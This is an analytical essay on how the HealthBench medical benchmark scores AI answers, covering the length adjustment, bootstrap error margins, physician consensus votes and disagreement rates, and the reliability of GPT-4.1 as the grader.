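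Very short answers can also score badly because they omit important details. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sorted their system's answers on HealthBench Professional by length, those under 2,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.47. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Some questions need longer answers, so these figures don't show how lengthening a given answer would change its score. Beyond 5,000 characters, the benchmark's length penalty outweighed any gain. Cruz and Rey-Blanco told the system to cut filler but keep doses, warning signs and other details that rubrics tend to include, which reduced the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

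OpenAI added a length adjustment to HealthBench Professional, which the original HealthBench lacks. According to *InclusionMed*, the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* builds on the same method, which estimates how scores change as models write more or less verbosely. In its version, an answer of a chosen reference length keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains points.

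The length adjustment can be seen as a correction for points that a model earns merely by writing more, though it also deducts points for extra words that may be useful to a clinician. It acts as another weight, on brevity, set by a statistical estimate and a chosen reference length rather than by the physicians who wrote the rubric. In the NAVER team's results, it removed 52 of the 56 points that the wordier model had earned on HealthBench Hard, so it can affect a score more than all of the physicians' weights combined.

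### What the margin of error covers

Inspect Evals reports a margin of error for the final score, which it estimates with the bootstrap method. The software draws conversations at random from the graded set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, then computes their mean score. It repeats this process 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 means shows how much the score might have varied with a different sample of similar conversations.

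In Inspect Evals' tests on 250 conversations, o3 scored 0.505 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.502, each with a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored clearly lower, at 0.415. With all 5,000 conversations, the standard error would shrink to roughly 0.0045, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.009.

The software uses the same rubric every time it draws a given conversation, so the apparent precision doesn't account for the choice of physician. If physician 1 wrote the rubric for the headache conversation, answer X beats answer Y in all 1,000 repetitions, and none of them shows whether X would still win under a rubric written by physician 2.

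If each rubric had a different author, the bootstrap would capture some of this variation, because resampling conversations would also resample physicians. But each physician must have written many rubrics, about 19 if they were split evenly. If a physician's preferences created a correlation of just 0.05 between a model's scores on those 19 conversations, the true standard error would be about 38% larger than the bootstrap's. The 0.05 is only an assumption. Estimating the true standard error would require resampling physicians along with all their conversations, which isn't possible with the released rubrics because they don't identify their authors.

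Even resampling the physicians would only account for the choice of this panel from a larger group of similar physicians. If the whole panel gives less weight to plain language than patients would, every resample will too.

These uncertainties matter most when models score close together. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight models on the original HealthBench and left the benchmark out of its index because their scores differed too little. A different panel of physicians could plausibly reverse the order of two models with similar scores, even if their margins of error don't overlap.

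## The consensus criteria and the communicative values in them

The consensus criteria are the only part of a HealthBench rubric that physicians vote on. A majority decides whether a ready-made criterion suits a conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas count 30 distinct texts among the 34 criteria, because one text occurs three times and two others twice. Presumably the same behaviour is desirable in more than one type of situation.

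Physicians decide by vote whether a criterion applies to a conversation, and the model grader later decides whether a reply meets it. For example, if a user describes crushing chest pain, the physicians vote on whether the conversation calls for an emergency referral, and the grader decides whether "you may want to get this looked at today" is a clear enough referral. Inspect Evals describes the criteria as "34 critical behaviors with strong physician agreement", which is easy to misread because physicians can agree that a behaviour suits a conversation and still disagree about whether a particular reply shows it.

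### What a majority vote leaves out

The emergency-referral conversations show the vote's results most clearly. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 482 conversations by the physicians' majority category. It counts 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conditional cases, where the need for emergency care depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as the age of a feverish baby. It excludes the other 29 because they had no single majority category.

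Three physicians could produce such a conversation by choosing one category each. Since the categories run from less to more urgent, "conditional" would be a natural compromise. The physician who sees an emergency would prefer a conditional warning to none, and the one who sees no emergency would prefer it to an unconditional one. A majority rule ignores this ordering and returns no category. Physicians disagree most about the right level of alarm in conversations like these, so when they are left out, the remaining conversations show more agreement than there is in medical practice.

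The same thing happens on a larger scale in HealthBench Consensus, which uses only these criteria and leaves out 1,329 of the original 5,000 conversations.

Chance also plays a part when few people vote. Suppose that a share $p$ of all physicians would call a criterion appropriate for a certain conversation. If OpenAI asked three of them at random, the probability of a majority in favour would be

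$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A criterion that 90% of physicians support would pass 97% of the time, one that 60% support would pass 65% of the time, and one that 40% support would pass 35% of the time. The filter therefore works well on criteria that nearly all physicians accept or reject, but whether a contested criterion passes depends heavily on which physicians vote. A larger panel would reduce this effect.

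A majority vote also gives no extra weight to the person who knows most, so two family doctors can outvote a neurologist who recognises an unusual sign of a stroke. The voters could only accept or reject what OpenAI gave them. A physician who thought the reply should ask whether anyone is at home with the patient could not add that to the vote, although physicians could include such things in the criteria they wrote for single conversations.

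### General and specific criteria

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of those conversation-specific criteria. One gives 7 points to a reply that "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and the other deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Neither would be much use in a conversation about neck pain, whereas one of the consensus criteria requires a reply to contain no factually incorrect information, which suits almost any conversation.

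Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The rubrics for the 3,474 summaries contained 35,028 specific criteria and 6,152 consensus criteria (about 15% of the total). Conversations with any consensus criteria had about two each. Consensus criteria have much more influence in short rubrics, making up 57% of the criteria on accuracy and completeness in rubrics with only two or three criteria in total, compared with 9% in rubrics with eight or more.

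The summaries earned 84.2% of the available points on consensus criteria and 38.2% on all criteria. Chatbots also do well on the consensus criteria. Inspect Evals lists results that OpenAI reported for HealthBench Consensus, with error rates of 8% for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One would expect roughly this from a majority filter, since developers already train for many of the behaviours that most physicians endorse.

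Graders can also miss errors when a criterion is worded generally. Agnoli and colleagues report that 93.4% of the summaries whose rubric included a check for factually incorrect information passed it. Yet 28% of those that passed contained a claim that a physician had specifically listed as inaccurate or potentially harmful. Unlike the warfarin criterion, the general one doesn't describe the mistake in advance, so the grader must notice it unaided.

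The same vagueness leaves more room for interpretation. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had several language models grade the same replies. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same verdict on 87.6% of specific criteria but only 70.7% of consensus criteria. The grader therefore makes some of the value judgments that the vote was supposed to settle, such as what counts as clear or appropriate.

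### When to raise the alarm

In You et al.'s paraphrase, the emergency criterion requires a clear recommendation to seek immediate in-person care. For a non-emergency, the reply should offer a suitable next step. Under the conditional criterion, the reply should explain when immediate care would be necessary and either describe the likely scenarios or ask for the missing fact, but it should "avoid irrelevant or rare scenarios".

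That last requirement limits how many needless alarms are acceptable to catch one more emergency. A long list of rare dangers might save the occasional life, but it would also frighten many people with ordinary headaches, send some to crowded emergency departments and teach others to skip the warnings. A physician who has seen a missed case of meningitis could reasonably answer that a one-sentence warning is almost no burden and that readers can decide whether it applies. A colleague whose patients pay for their own ambulances might want even fewer warnings.

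Language models seem to judge conversations as more urgent than the majority of physicians did. You et al. asked five models to categorize the 453 conversations that had a single majority category. Each model classified at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies as emergencies, but assigned between 30% and 49% of them to a more urgent category, nearly always the conditional one. So the models mostly differed from the physicians over whether to raise the possibility of an emergency at all.

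The models chose labels rather than writing replies. Their instructions also defined the conditional category more narrowly than HealthBench does, because they required the model to seek the missing information before deciding. The wording probably made little difference for at least one of them, the commercial model Jev, which changed only 10 of its 453 choices when the researchers matched the definition to HealthBench's.

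Tone is a further choice. *ClinAlign* (2026), which trains medical models on clinicians' preferences, uses the same three levels of urgency and recommends "calm, non-alarmist language" for conditional cases. This suits a reader who panics easily, but someone inclined to sleep off chest pain might need blunter wording. A rubric written before anyone knows which reader is asking has to favour one of them.

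### Asking, hedging and answering

HealthBench's context-seeking criteria concern whether a model should answer now or ask a question first. Asking first makes the advice safer but delays it, and some users will give up before they get any.

You et al. measured this trade-off on CARE-Bench, another benchmark, where information about a patient arrives in stages. At 37 of 135 decision points, the reference answer was to ask for more information. When Jev had to choose between asking and three levels of care, it asked at only 3 of those 37 points. When asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev correctly answered no at 36 of the 37, but it also answered no at 54 of the 98 points where there was already enough. A benchmark that rewards asking without penalising needless questions would favour asking too often, though many patients would find that exasperating.

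*PatientAgentBench* (2026) marks down a model that gives advice without first asking clarifying questions. It makes an exception for unmistakable emergencies, such as difficulty breathing, where it treats immediate escalation as correct.

Hedging raises a similar problem. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians sorted conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Uncertainty is reducible when the user left out a detail or phrased something ambiguously, and irreducible when medicine has no settled answer. Other conversations involve no real uncertainty. These distinctions imply that the right amount of hedging varies, since a reply about an unproven supplement should admit that the evidence is thin, but hedging about whether antibiotics cure a cold would mislead people.

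The value behind this is that confidence should match the evidence. Most physicians would probably endorse that in the abstract, but its application is more contentious. A parent deciding at midnight whether to drive to hospital may get more help from a best guess than from an accurate account of everything still unclear. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which draws on HealthBench's consensus criteria, favors directness in emergencies, reserving its top mark for timely escalation "without clinically consequential hedging". But a physician might reply that a confident wrong answer is worse than a vague one, which at least leaves the reader looking for help.

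Zheng and colleagues address one form of hedging in the 73 general criteria behind ClinConsensus. One criterion is whether the model avoids substituting phrases such as "please consult a physician" for a substantive answer. Another is whether it deals with the user's main question near the beginning. The Chinese physicians who built the benchmark used the 73 criteria only as references while writing criteria for each case, so the general values influenced the rubric but were not scored directly. This lets a physician set aside a general rule where it doesn't fit, but makes it harder for an outsider to tell which values influenced the result.

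### How technical and how long

In expertise-tailored communication, plain words help most people but can be less precise than technical terms. For example, "a problem with your heart rhythm" covers both harmless extra beats and conditions that can kill. The user may also know more than their phrasing suggests. Someone who has lived with type 1 diabetes for twenty years may understand insulin pumps better than many doctors. A newly diagnosed patient might also want the technical term, to look it up or use it at their next appointment.

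Zheng and colleagues' first general criterion takes another approach and measures whether the model proactively assesses how much the user knows. The model then doesn't have to guess from a single message, but it may ask yet another question before answering.

The response-depth criteria concern how much detail to give. A frightened person may take in only three sentences, so a shorter reply can communicate more. The opposing view is that leaving out detail is worse than including too much, because readers can skip what they don't need. HealthBench's specific criteria often favour the second view. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, the search summaries averaged 283 words and earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, which the researchers attribute partly to their brevity. Physicians could vote for a concise answer in a conversation, but the criterion rewarding concision could be outnumbered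 by specific criteria that each require another fact.

### Facts, values and what a vote can establish

In Borgohain and Mariathas's classification, the 70.3% that most of the three language models labelled normative amounts to 52 of the 74 separate statements in the 30 texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the label most often and Gemini 3 Pro least. On average, two models gave the same label 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. The kappa of 0.43 compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

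$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.43$$

The labels are difficult to apply because a single criterion can fit several of them. "Tells a user with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance" relies on the fact that early treatment prevents disability, describes a procedure, and includes a judgment about what the user ought to do. The figure is good evidence that value judgments predominate, but not that their share is close to 70%.

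The nearest comparison for criteria written for single conversations is HealthBench Professional. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) classified its 1,135 criteria and found 150 (13%) that were not clinical, such as those about formatting or seeking context. The other 87% can also involve value judgments, since a clinical recommendation to operate weighs a patient's risks against the benefits. Still, the gap suggests that OpenAI's general criteria deal much more with how to behave towards a user than criteria written for single conversations do.

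Like an average, a majority vote is easier to justify for facts than for values. If three physicians each have an 80% chance of being right about a drug interaction, and they make their mistakes independently, the formula $3p^2 - 2p^3$ gives their majority about a 90% chance of being right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave the general version of this argument, which assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. There may be no such answer to the question of how many needless alarms are tolerable. In that case a majority shows only what most of the voters preferred, which is still a reason to follow it, but on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy.

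### A rubric that nobody wanted

Voting on criteria separately can also produce a combination that no voter supports. Suppose three physicians consider a conversation about back pain, and each thinks two of three criteria are appropriate.

| Criterion | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the user to a doctor | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 2–1 |
| Gives a full explanation | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
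| Keeps the answer short | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 2–1 |

All three criteria pass, although no physician wanted all three. If the criteria carry equal weight, each physician's ideal reply scores two thirds, and only a reply that no physician considered ideal scores full marks.

This outcome can be defended because the combined rubric differs from each physician's view on only one criterion, for a total of three disagreements. Adopting any single physician's view would produce four, two with each of the other physicians. A vote on whole rubrics would end in a tie, with one vote for each physician's version. The combined rubric is therefore a decent compromise, provided that a reply can do all three things. But if the physicians all believe that a short answer has room for a full explanation or a proper referral but not both, the vote has produced a standard that each of them considers impossible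 to meet.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a related result about logically connected judgments in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), which helped found the theory of judgment aggregation. Suppose three physicians agree that a user should go to hospital tonight if and only if the symptoms could be serious and waiting until morning would be dangerous. Physician 1 accepts both conditions, physician 2 accepts only that the symptoms could be serious, and physician 3 accepts only that waiting would be dangerous. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes sending the user to hospital, so the group's judgments are inconsistent even though each physician's are consistent.

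List and Pettit showed that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. For propositions connected in this way, no rule can handle every combination of consistent individual views while treating all voters equally, deciding every proposition by the same method, and always producing complete and consistent judgments.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the back-pain example, because "refer", "explain fully" and "keep it short" don't contradict one another. HealthBench also just adds up points, so it produces no conclusion from its consensus criteria that could conflict with them. The theorem becomes relevant only if we include the physicians' shared belief that a reply can't do everything at once.

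It applies more closely to the three levels of urgency, since a conversation should belong to exactly one. When three physicians choose different levels, a majority rejects each level, even though all three agree that one must be right. Leaving such a conversation without a category avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness. This is sensible for a benchmark, which can do without a verdict on 29 conversations, but a clinician facing the same patient would have to pick a level.

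The exact pattern in the back-pain example is probably rare among the consensus criteria, because a conversation typically has only about two of them and belongs to a single theme, while referral and length belong to different themes. Conflicts seem more likely between a consensus criterion and the specific criteria in the same rubric, because physicians decide by majority vote that an answer should be short but don't vote on the facts it must include.

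## How often physicians disagree, and about what

OpenAI had 186 of the 262 physicians apply its consensus criteria to replies written by models. For each mark, a physician read a conversation, a reply and one criterion, and decided whether the reply met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 marks, which covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. At least two physicians marked each combination, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

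The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians agreed modestly more often than chance, with a kappa a little under 0.4. Physicians can disagree just as much on other medical judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which radiologists disagreed roughly 30–40% of the time, and pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline abnormalities.

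The 22.5% figure covers only part of what physicians could disagree about, because a majority had already judged each criterion suitable for its conversation and the exercise didn't involve point weights.

Disagreements from the writing stage sometimes survive in the rubrics. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and found contradictory criteria in the originals, such as a pair that scored stopping a medication at +7 and −10. They attribute such contradictions to combining several physicians' work without reconciling it. When pairs of Japanese physicians marked replies against the adapted rubrics, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items. That is close to the rate in OpenAI's data, although the adapted rubrics covered much more than the consensus criteria.

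Disagreement also varies somewhat with the type of conversation. Across the seven groups Borgohain and Mariathas compared, it was highest for context seeking (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest for hedging (19.2%).

### How the variation divides

If each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0, a variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation in the marks goes with who gave them, how much with what they were marking, and so on. Borgohain and Mariathas's main model has this form:

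$$\text{mark} = \text{average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{residual}$$

The physician term is positive for a physician who passes more replies than their colleagues and negative for one who is stricter. The criterion term is positive for a criterion that most replies meet. The residual is what these two terms leave unexplained.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
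|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Taking the square roots of the variances gives the typical differences from the average, which are about 7 percentage points for a physician's pass rate and about 17 for a criterion's.

The 81.8% of variation left in the residual includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the individual case. If two physicians both fail a reply that ignores a stroke and both pass one that says to call an ambulance, they agree completely, but the difference between the replies still goes into the residual.

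The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate disagreement between physicians from the rest of the residual. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas put that rate at 22.0%, which gives a variance of 0.11, or about three fifths of the total. Nearly all of this is in the residual, because general strictness accounts for so little. The rest of the residual, slightly under a quarter of the total variance, reflects differences between replies that the physicians agreed on.

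Borgohain and Mariathas also decomposed the variation in disagreement to see whether some criteria divide physicians more than others. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of that variation, depending on the method. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but the criterion is a poor predictor of whether two physicians will disagree about a particular reply.

### Explanations that account for little

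A few eccentric physicians do not seem to have caused much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven with unusual marking patterns, and removing their votes changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians were no more or less likely to disagree when marking cases in their own specialty, even though a cardiologist may read a reply about chest pain differently from a dermatologist. The evidence for this is weak because the data don't include the physicians' specialties. The researchers had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation, then assumed that each physician's specialty was the most common one among the conversations they had marked. On average, that specialty made up only about 42% of a physician's cases, so many of the guesses may have been wrong.

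The conversation's medical specialty also made little difference. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. Disagreement varied somewhat across the 26 specialties overall, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Adding HealthBench's own labels (themes, categories and axes) to the model also made little difference, changing the residual variance by about 0.1%. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria with more normative wording, but a model that combined normative wording, the criterion's word count and the reply's length explained only 1.2% of the variation.

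The researchers then tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested case above an uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based on simple features such as word counts scored 0.58, and those based on text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, scored 0.485. By comparison, an earlier study of eye scans for diabetic retinopathy achieved 0.78.

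The embedding result doesn't show that disagreement is random. A general-purpose embedding is good at telling a conversation about asthma from one about insulin. But physicians may disagree about whether "you may want to get this looked at today" is urgent enough, and those few words would barely change the embedding of the whole text.

### Middling replies and missing information

Physicians mostly agreed on very good and very bad replies and split on those in between. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94% and on 38.5% where it was below 50%. The fitted curve shows disagreement falling again for very bad replies, but these two figures don't, because the lower band mixes bad replies with middling ones.

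Some of this pattern is arithmetical, because a case on which two physicians split has a pass rate of 50% by definition. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis using a measure of each case's quality that excluded its own marks. The effect remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

The other pattern concerns uncertainty. Physicians had separately labelled 711 conversations as having reducible uncertainty (missing or ambiguous information), only irreducible uncertainty (unsettled medical questions) or none.

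| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement (cases where physicians split divided by cases where they didn't) are 28.0/72.0, or 0.39, when information is missing and 13.2/86.8, or 0.15, when nothing is uncertain. That gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so the data don't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

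Physicians agree as well on unsettled medicine as on settled medicine. If they agree that the evidence for a supplement is thin, they probably also agree that the reply should say so, and they can easily check whether it does. But when a parent asks about a fever without giving the baby's age, a reply could ask for the age, explain what to do at each age, or send the family straight to hospital, and physicians have to decide which of these is good enough.

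The gap may have other causes. OpenAI applied different consensus criteria to different types of conversation, so the criteria in one group may have been harder to judge. The labels also came from a consensus among physicians, so conversations where they couldn't agree on whether the medicine was settled may have received no label, and those could be the most contentious.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling the information gaps in conversations could reduce disagreement. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation, so the improvement might be small. Filling the gaps could also defeat the purpose of the context-seeking conversations. If the parent gives the baby's age, physicians may agree more about the reply, but the conversation no longer tests whether the model would have asked for it.

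### Strictness and values

The low share for physician identity means that few physicians are generally stricter or more lenient than the rest, but it doesn't show that physicians share the same values. Suppose physicians A and B mark whether each of 20 replies suggests a suitable next step. Ten replies advise going to hospital immediately and ten advise waiting until morning. A worries most about missed emergencies and passes only the replies that advise going to hospital, while B worries most about needless visits and passes only those that advise waiting. They look equally strict because each passes half the replies, but they disagree on all 20.

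Borgohain and Mariathas describe such differences with terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a general tendency to be strict. Pattern noise is a person's particular reaction to certain cases, such as A's reaction to advice to wait. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might mark the same reply differently after a bad night's sleep. The 2.4% measures only level noise, and the other two fall into the residual.

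Differences in physicians' values would appear mainly as pattern noise, but so would differences in their medical knowledge and in how they read an ambiguous sentence. HealthBench's data can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise because no physician marked the same case twice. In one study, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas speculate from this that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of HealthBench's residual, but diagnosing tissue under a microscope is a rather different task from judging written advice.

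Adding a term for physicians who are strict on some criteria and lenient on others halved the criterion component of the variance and left the residual unchanged. The paper mentions this result only in passing, but it may be the best statistical hint of lasting differences between physicians. If the new term absorbed the half that the criterion component lost, it accounts for about 8% of the variance, more than three times the share for general strictness. The 8% is only a rough guess, because such a term would normally reduce the residual.

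OpenAI's explanation for the disagreement, as Borgohain and Mariathas quote it, includes risk tolerance, communication style, unclear criteria and differences in specialisation. The first two are close to the decisions that makers of this kind of benchmark face about how cautious or direct a good reply should be. The list doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

Missing information and differing values can also combine to cause disagreement. If the feverish baby is five weeks old, both A and B would send the family to hospital. If the age is unknown, A may insist on hospital in case the baby is very young, while B may accept a reply that asks for the age. Supplying the age would end the disagreement without changing how either physician weighs a missed emergency against a needless visit. Differing values may therefore still explain much of the higher disagreement in conversations that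 lack information.

### Averaging disagreement away or keeping it

If physicians disagree because of slips and tiredness, the obvious remedy is to average marks from more physicians. If they disagree because they hold different values, a larger panel gives a better estimate of their average preference, but that average still hides the minority's view. Benchmark builders have to decide how to handle disagreement without knowing how much of it comes from each source.

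When physicians disagree, many studies use the majority's mark. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) did this with a sample of 1,000 HealthBench cases and excluded ties. Because 94.1% of HealthBench's cases have exactly two graders, nearly every disagreement is a one-to-one tie, so excluding ties removes most of the cases on which physicians disagreed.

Leaving out contested cases also changes the kind of cases that remain. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares automated graders with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench cases. Of all the physicians' marks, 77% were "met", but among the cases on which they agreed, the share was 85.2%. The exclusion therefore makes the replies look better and the physicians look more united.

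Han and Kim also tested the idea that disagreement shows where a rubric needs clearer wording. They used five language models as graders, found the five HealthBench criteria on which the models disagreed most, and had one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. The rewriting had no detectable effect on the models' agreement with one another. Their agreement with the physicians fell slightly, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. Only 15% of the cases involved a rewritten criterion, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Han and Kim point out that an editor who clarifies an ambiguous criterion without consulting people may choose a meaning the human graders never had in mind.

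Adjudication is another way to reach a single answer. Hisada and colleagues had a group of authors, mainly the physicians among them, resolve every difference between the two reviewers. This is reasonable when one reviewer has overlooked a sentence, but when the reviewers differ over how cautious a reply should be, it replaces their preferences with the adjudicators'. Hisada and colleagues did publish the physicians' revisions and reasons, so others can revisit the decisions.

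Borgohain and Mariathas propose preserving the disagreement by reporting the full distribution of marks, so that a reader can tell a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. They also suggest measuring performance separately on consensus and contested cases. Under the first proposal, if seven of ten physicians said a reply met a 10-point criterion, a benchmark could publish the seven-to-three split beside the score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compare automated graders on HealthBench and other datasets in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They use the majority mark as the correct answer, but report unanimous and split cases separately because disagreement can be informative.

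With only two graders, however, a case can be put in the wrong group by chance. If physicians as a whole were evenly divided over a reply, two chosen at random would still agree half the time. If one in five dissented, two would agree 68% of the time. Many cases that appear settled may therefore be contested ones on which the two graders happened to agree.

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected more opinions for *AcuityBench*. They started with 453 of HealthBench's emergency-referral conversations, presumably the same 453 that had a single majority category in You and colleagues' count, and kept 369. Emergency physicians, five per conversation, rated many of these again on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. The researchers classed 61 of the 369 as ambiguous, even though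 OpenAI's physicians had apparently reached a majority on all of them. The ambiguous share must be higher among the rerated conversations, because the researchers kept some of HealthBench's labels unchanged.

Adding cases from other datasets gave them 217 ambiguous cases. They kept the spread of physicians' ratings for each case and compared it with the spread of answers from 12 language models, each answering five times. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. A model's answers would have to move by an average of 0.8 to almost 1 level to match the physicians' ratings. With only five ratings and five answers per case, some of that distance would appear by chance even if a model and the physicians had the same underlying spread.

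Keeping the ratings also let the researchers examine what the physicians disagreed about. They showed GPT-5.4 the panel's ratings and asked it to identify the point in dispute and choose a level. A physician then reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and rated the model's description of the dispute at least 4 out of 5 in all of them. But the reviewer agreed with the model's chosen level in only 10 cases and with the panel's median in 6. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that disagreement in such cases more often comes from answering the same clinical question differently than from failing to see what is uncertain. This is consistent with a difference in risk tolerance, but the evidence is one reviewer's judgment of 20 cases.

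A model's measured agreement with experts can change considerably depending on whether it has to match any one of them or the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated grading, describes a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Accepting a match with any expert can give the model credit for matching an expert's mistake, while requiring a match with the majority means counting every minority view as an error.

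It is also difficult for HealthBench to report disagreement for new models, because the physicians marked particular replies written before the benchmark's release, and a new model will write different ones. Borgohain and Mariathas's attempts suggest that software can't yet predict which of the new replies would divide physicians. Linzmayer and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching the disagreement to the conversation, which stays the same for every model. That works for disagreement about how urgent a situation is, but not about whether a particular sentence conveys the urgency clearly enough.

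Borgohain and Mariathas's first priority for future work is to show physicians the same case twice. If their marks changed at random, averaging would be the right way to handle much of the disagreement. If two physicians disagreed and each gave the same mark both times, OpenAI would still need to ask them why, because one might have a different tolerance for risk or might not know how dangerous a fever is in a five-week-old.

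## The model that grades in the physicians' place

Physicians can disagree about a reply, but HealthBench needs one verdict on each criterion to calculate a score. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4.1 gives every verdict. Any bias it has therefore affects every score, whereas the biases of 186 physicians would partly cancel out.

### One criterion at a time

GPT-4.1 grades each criterion in a separate call, with no record of its earlier grades. Inspect Evals estimates 10 to 20 calls per conversation, and scoring one model on the whole benchmark takes at least 48,562 calls.

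*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reprints the grading instructions, which clarify some points that a physician's wording may leave open. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them. A reply that gives a drug's name and dose but not its timing gets no credit on a criterion that asks for all three, although a physician might have given partial credit. If a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", however, the reply need not mention any of them. A reply that mentions only cramps meets a criterion about the side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". For criteria that describe faults, the grader must say whether the reply has the fault, so a concise reply should be marked false on "is overly verbose".

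Accounts differ on whether the grader is given the point weight. Hisada and colleagues, who translated OpenAI's official instructions into Japanese, include the weight with each criterion. Pombal and colleagues say that the grader has no access to it. This could matter if a grader is less likely to mark a fault as present when its input shows that the fault deducts 10 points.

The same grader can also return different verdicts on the same reply. Flathers and colleagues note that the original software runs the grader at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some randomness, and they used 0 to make their verdicts repeatable. When Hisada and colleagues graded identical replies twice against unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Their grader was Qwen3.8-27B, and GPT-4.1 may be more or less stable. At that rate, just under one verdict would change in a typical rubric of 11 criteria. That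 could noticeably alter one conversation's score, but random changes would mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations.

### How macro F1 works

Simple agreement is a poor test of a grader because physicians mark most criteria as met. In *MAM-AI*, a grader that always answered "met" would have been right in 85.2% of the cases where the physicians agreed.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring the two labels separately and averaging the results. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* gives the formula for each label $c$:

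$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

For the label "not met", $TP$ is the number of cases that both the grader and the physicians label "not met". $FP$ is the number that only the grader labels "not met", and $FN$ is the number that only the physicians do. Suppose physicians mark 80 of 100 cases as met and 20 as not met.

| | Careful grader | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 68 | 80 |
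| Only the physicians say met | 12 | 0 |
| Both say not met | 12 | 0 |
| Only the physicians say not met | 8 | 20 |
| Simple agreement | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.545 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.709 | 0.444 |

The two graders have the same simple agreement, but macro F1 shows that one of them never finds a failure.

### What GPT-4.1's result means

GPT-4.1 has a macro F1 of 0.709 on OpenAI's meta-evaluation, the same as the careful grader in the example. Its errors may be distributed differently, but the example shows the kind of errors a grader with that score can make. The careful grader agrees with the physicians four times out of five, but they would dispute half of its 24 "not met" verdicts.

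Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement among physicians and agreement between the model grader and physicians both ranged from 55% to 75%. These percentages probably come from a stricter measure than the share of identical verdicts, because pairs of physicians gave identical verdicts about 78% of the time. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

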